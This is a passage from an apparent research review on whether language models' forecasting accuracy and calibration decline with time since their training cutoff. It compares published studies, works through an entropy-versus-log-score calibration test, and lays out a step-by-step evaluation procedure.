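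| Model | Training cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

Accuracy still declined when the models could read up to five news articles published before the resolution date. When they could read the article that contained the answer, accuracy was around 90%, but it still declined slightly for most models. Dai and colleagues conclude that models need retraining because both their facts and their internal representations become outdated.

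Yuan and colleagues found no clear link between performance on Metaculus questions and the time since a model's cutoff. However, their samples were small, and the models they compared also differed in size and training, which could hide an effect of distance.

#### Why the results disagree

Much of the decline in accuracy on the news test happened before the models' cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on four-option questions fell by about 7 percentage points between 2020 and 2023, all within its training period. This is probably because models remember recent events less well, since less text about them existed at the time of training. Dai and colleagues give yearly rates of decline before and after the cutoff for five models and two question types. The decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons and less steep in four.

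GPT-3.5 was tested over the longest period after its cutoff. Its accuracy on four-option questions was 44% in 2022, 41% in 2023 and 43% in 2024. On yes-or-no questions, it fell from 59% to 56% over the same years. That is a much smaller decline than the average over the whole test, although a weak model has less accuracy to lose.

Memory may also explain why accuracy fell on later questions even when the models were given an article containing the answer. On older questions, a model could combine the article with what it had learned in training, but on later ones it had only the article.

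The questions themselves may have become harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* had human forecasts with which to check this, but Dai and colleagues did not. They also changed the models that wrote and filtered the questions after September 2024, so the last months of the test are not fully comparable with the rest.

The paper's appendix suggests that the source of the questions matters. In a repeat of the test without news, on yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms, accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend. The paper attributes this to poor questions, a changing mix of topics and too few early questions. Only 28% of 50 randomly chosen raw questions were well defined. The filtered set averaged just 26 questions a month before October 2022, so chance alone would move a month's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, enough to obscure a decline of 14 points over five years. The results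 on these questions therefore neither confirm the decline nor rule it out.

Neither study settles whether calibration gets worse with distance from the cutoff. Dai and colleagues scored only accuracy. Their closest proxy for model confidence is the refusal rate, which rose over time for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They counted refusals as wrong answers, although refusing can be a sign of appropriate caution. Accuracy still fell when they excluded refusals. Yuan and colleagues recorded confidence, but without a reliability curve, their results don't show whether it was justified.

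### Testing calibration in distance bands

Falling accuracy doesn't harm calibration if confidence falls by the same amount. Suppose a test has equal numbers of likely and unlikely events in each of three bands of distance from the cutoff. The likely events happen 80% of the time in the nearest band, 70% in the middle band and 60% in the farthest. The unlikely events happen 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. Model A always forecasts 80% for likely events and 20% for unlikely ones, while Model B forecasts the true frequencies in each band.

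| Months since cutoff | Accuracy of both models | A: entropy | A: log score | B: entropy | B: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7–12 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 13–24 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both models lose accuracy at the same rate, but only A becomes overconfident. In the farthest band, A's log score of 0.78 is worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% every time.

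The table also shows a simple test. If a model is calibrated, its average entropy should equal its average log score in every band, whether entropy rises, falls or stays flat. For a group of events with forecast *p* and observed frequency *f*, the difference is

log score − entropy = (*p* − *f*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Log loss above entropy indicates overconfidence, and log loss below entropy indicates underconfidence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for generated text. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5 models but raised their log loss, a shift towards overconfidence. The study did not examine distance from the cutoff.

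The entropy test misses some errors. If events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time and events forecast at 30% happen 20% of the time, the model's forecasts are too high, but the two differences cancel. Forecasts of exactly 50% always contribute zero, however often the events happen. The tester therefore needs a reliability curve for each band as well. The entropy test has the advantage of using all the questions in a band at once, whereas a reliability curve divides them into groups. With 200 independent questions and well-calibrated forecasts of 80% and 20%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so Model A's difference of 0.14 in the middle band would be clear.

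A test for a real model could run as follows:

1. For each question, record the training cutoff, forecast date and deadline, and calculate the information gap and the forecast horizon separately.
2. Leave out questions from the first months after the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that this date can be too early, and leaked outcomes would make the nearest band look unusually good.
3. State the forecast date in the prompt, and check that the model accepts it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models often don't, and a model that misjudges the current date may also misjudge how old its knowledge is.
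4. Group the questions by type and keep the mix the same in every band. Report deadline questions separately from questions about the state of things on a given date.
5. Use models with different cutoffs, so that the same months are close for one model and distant for another. Otherwise a war or an election in the farthest band could look like an effect of distance.
6. For each band, show the reliability curve, the average entropy, the average log score and the score from always forecasting that band's base rate. Calculate intervals by resampling whole events or periods.

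If the log score exceeds entropy by about the same amount in every band, one correction may be enough for all of them. If the difference grows with distance, the tester can fit a separate slope to each band, or a single slope that changes gradually with distance if there are too few questions to fit each band separately. If the corrected forecasts in a band still score worse than the base rate on new questions, the base rate is the better forecast for that band.
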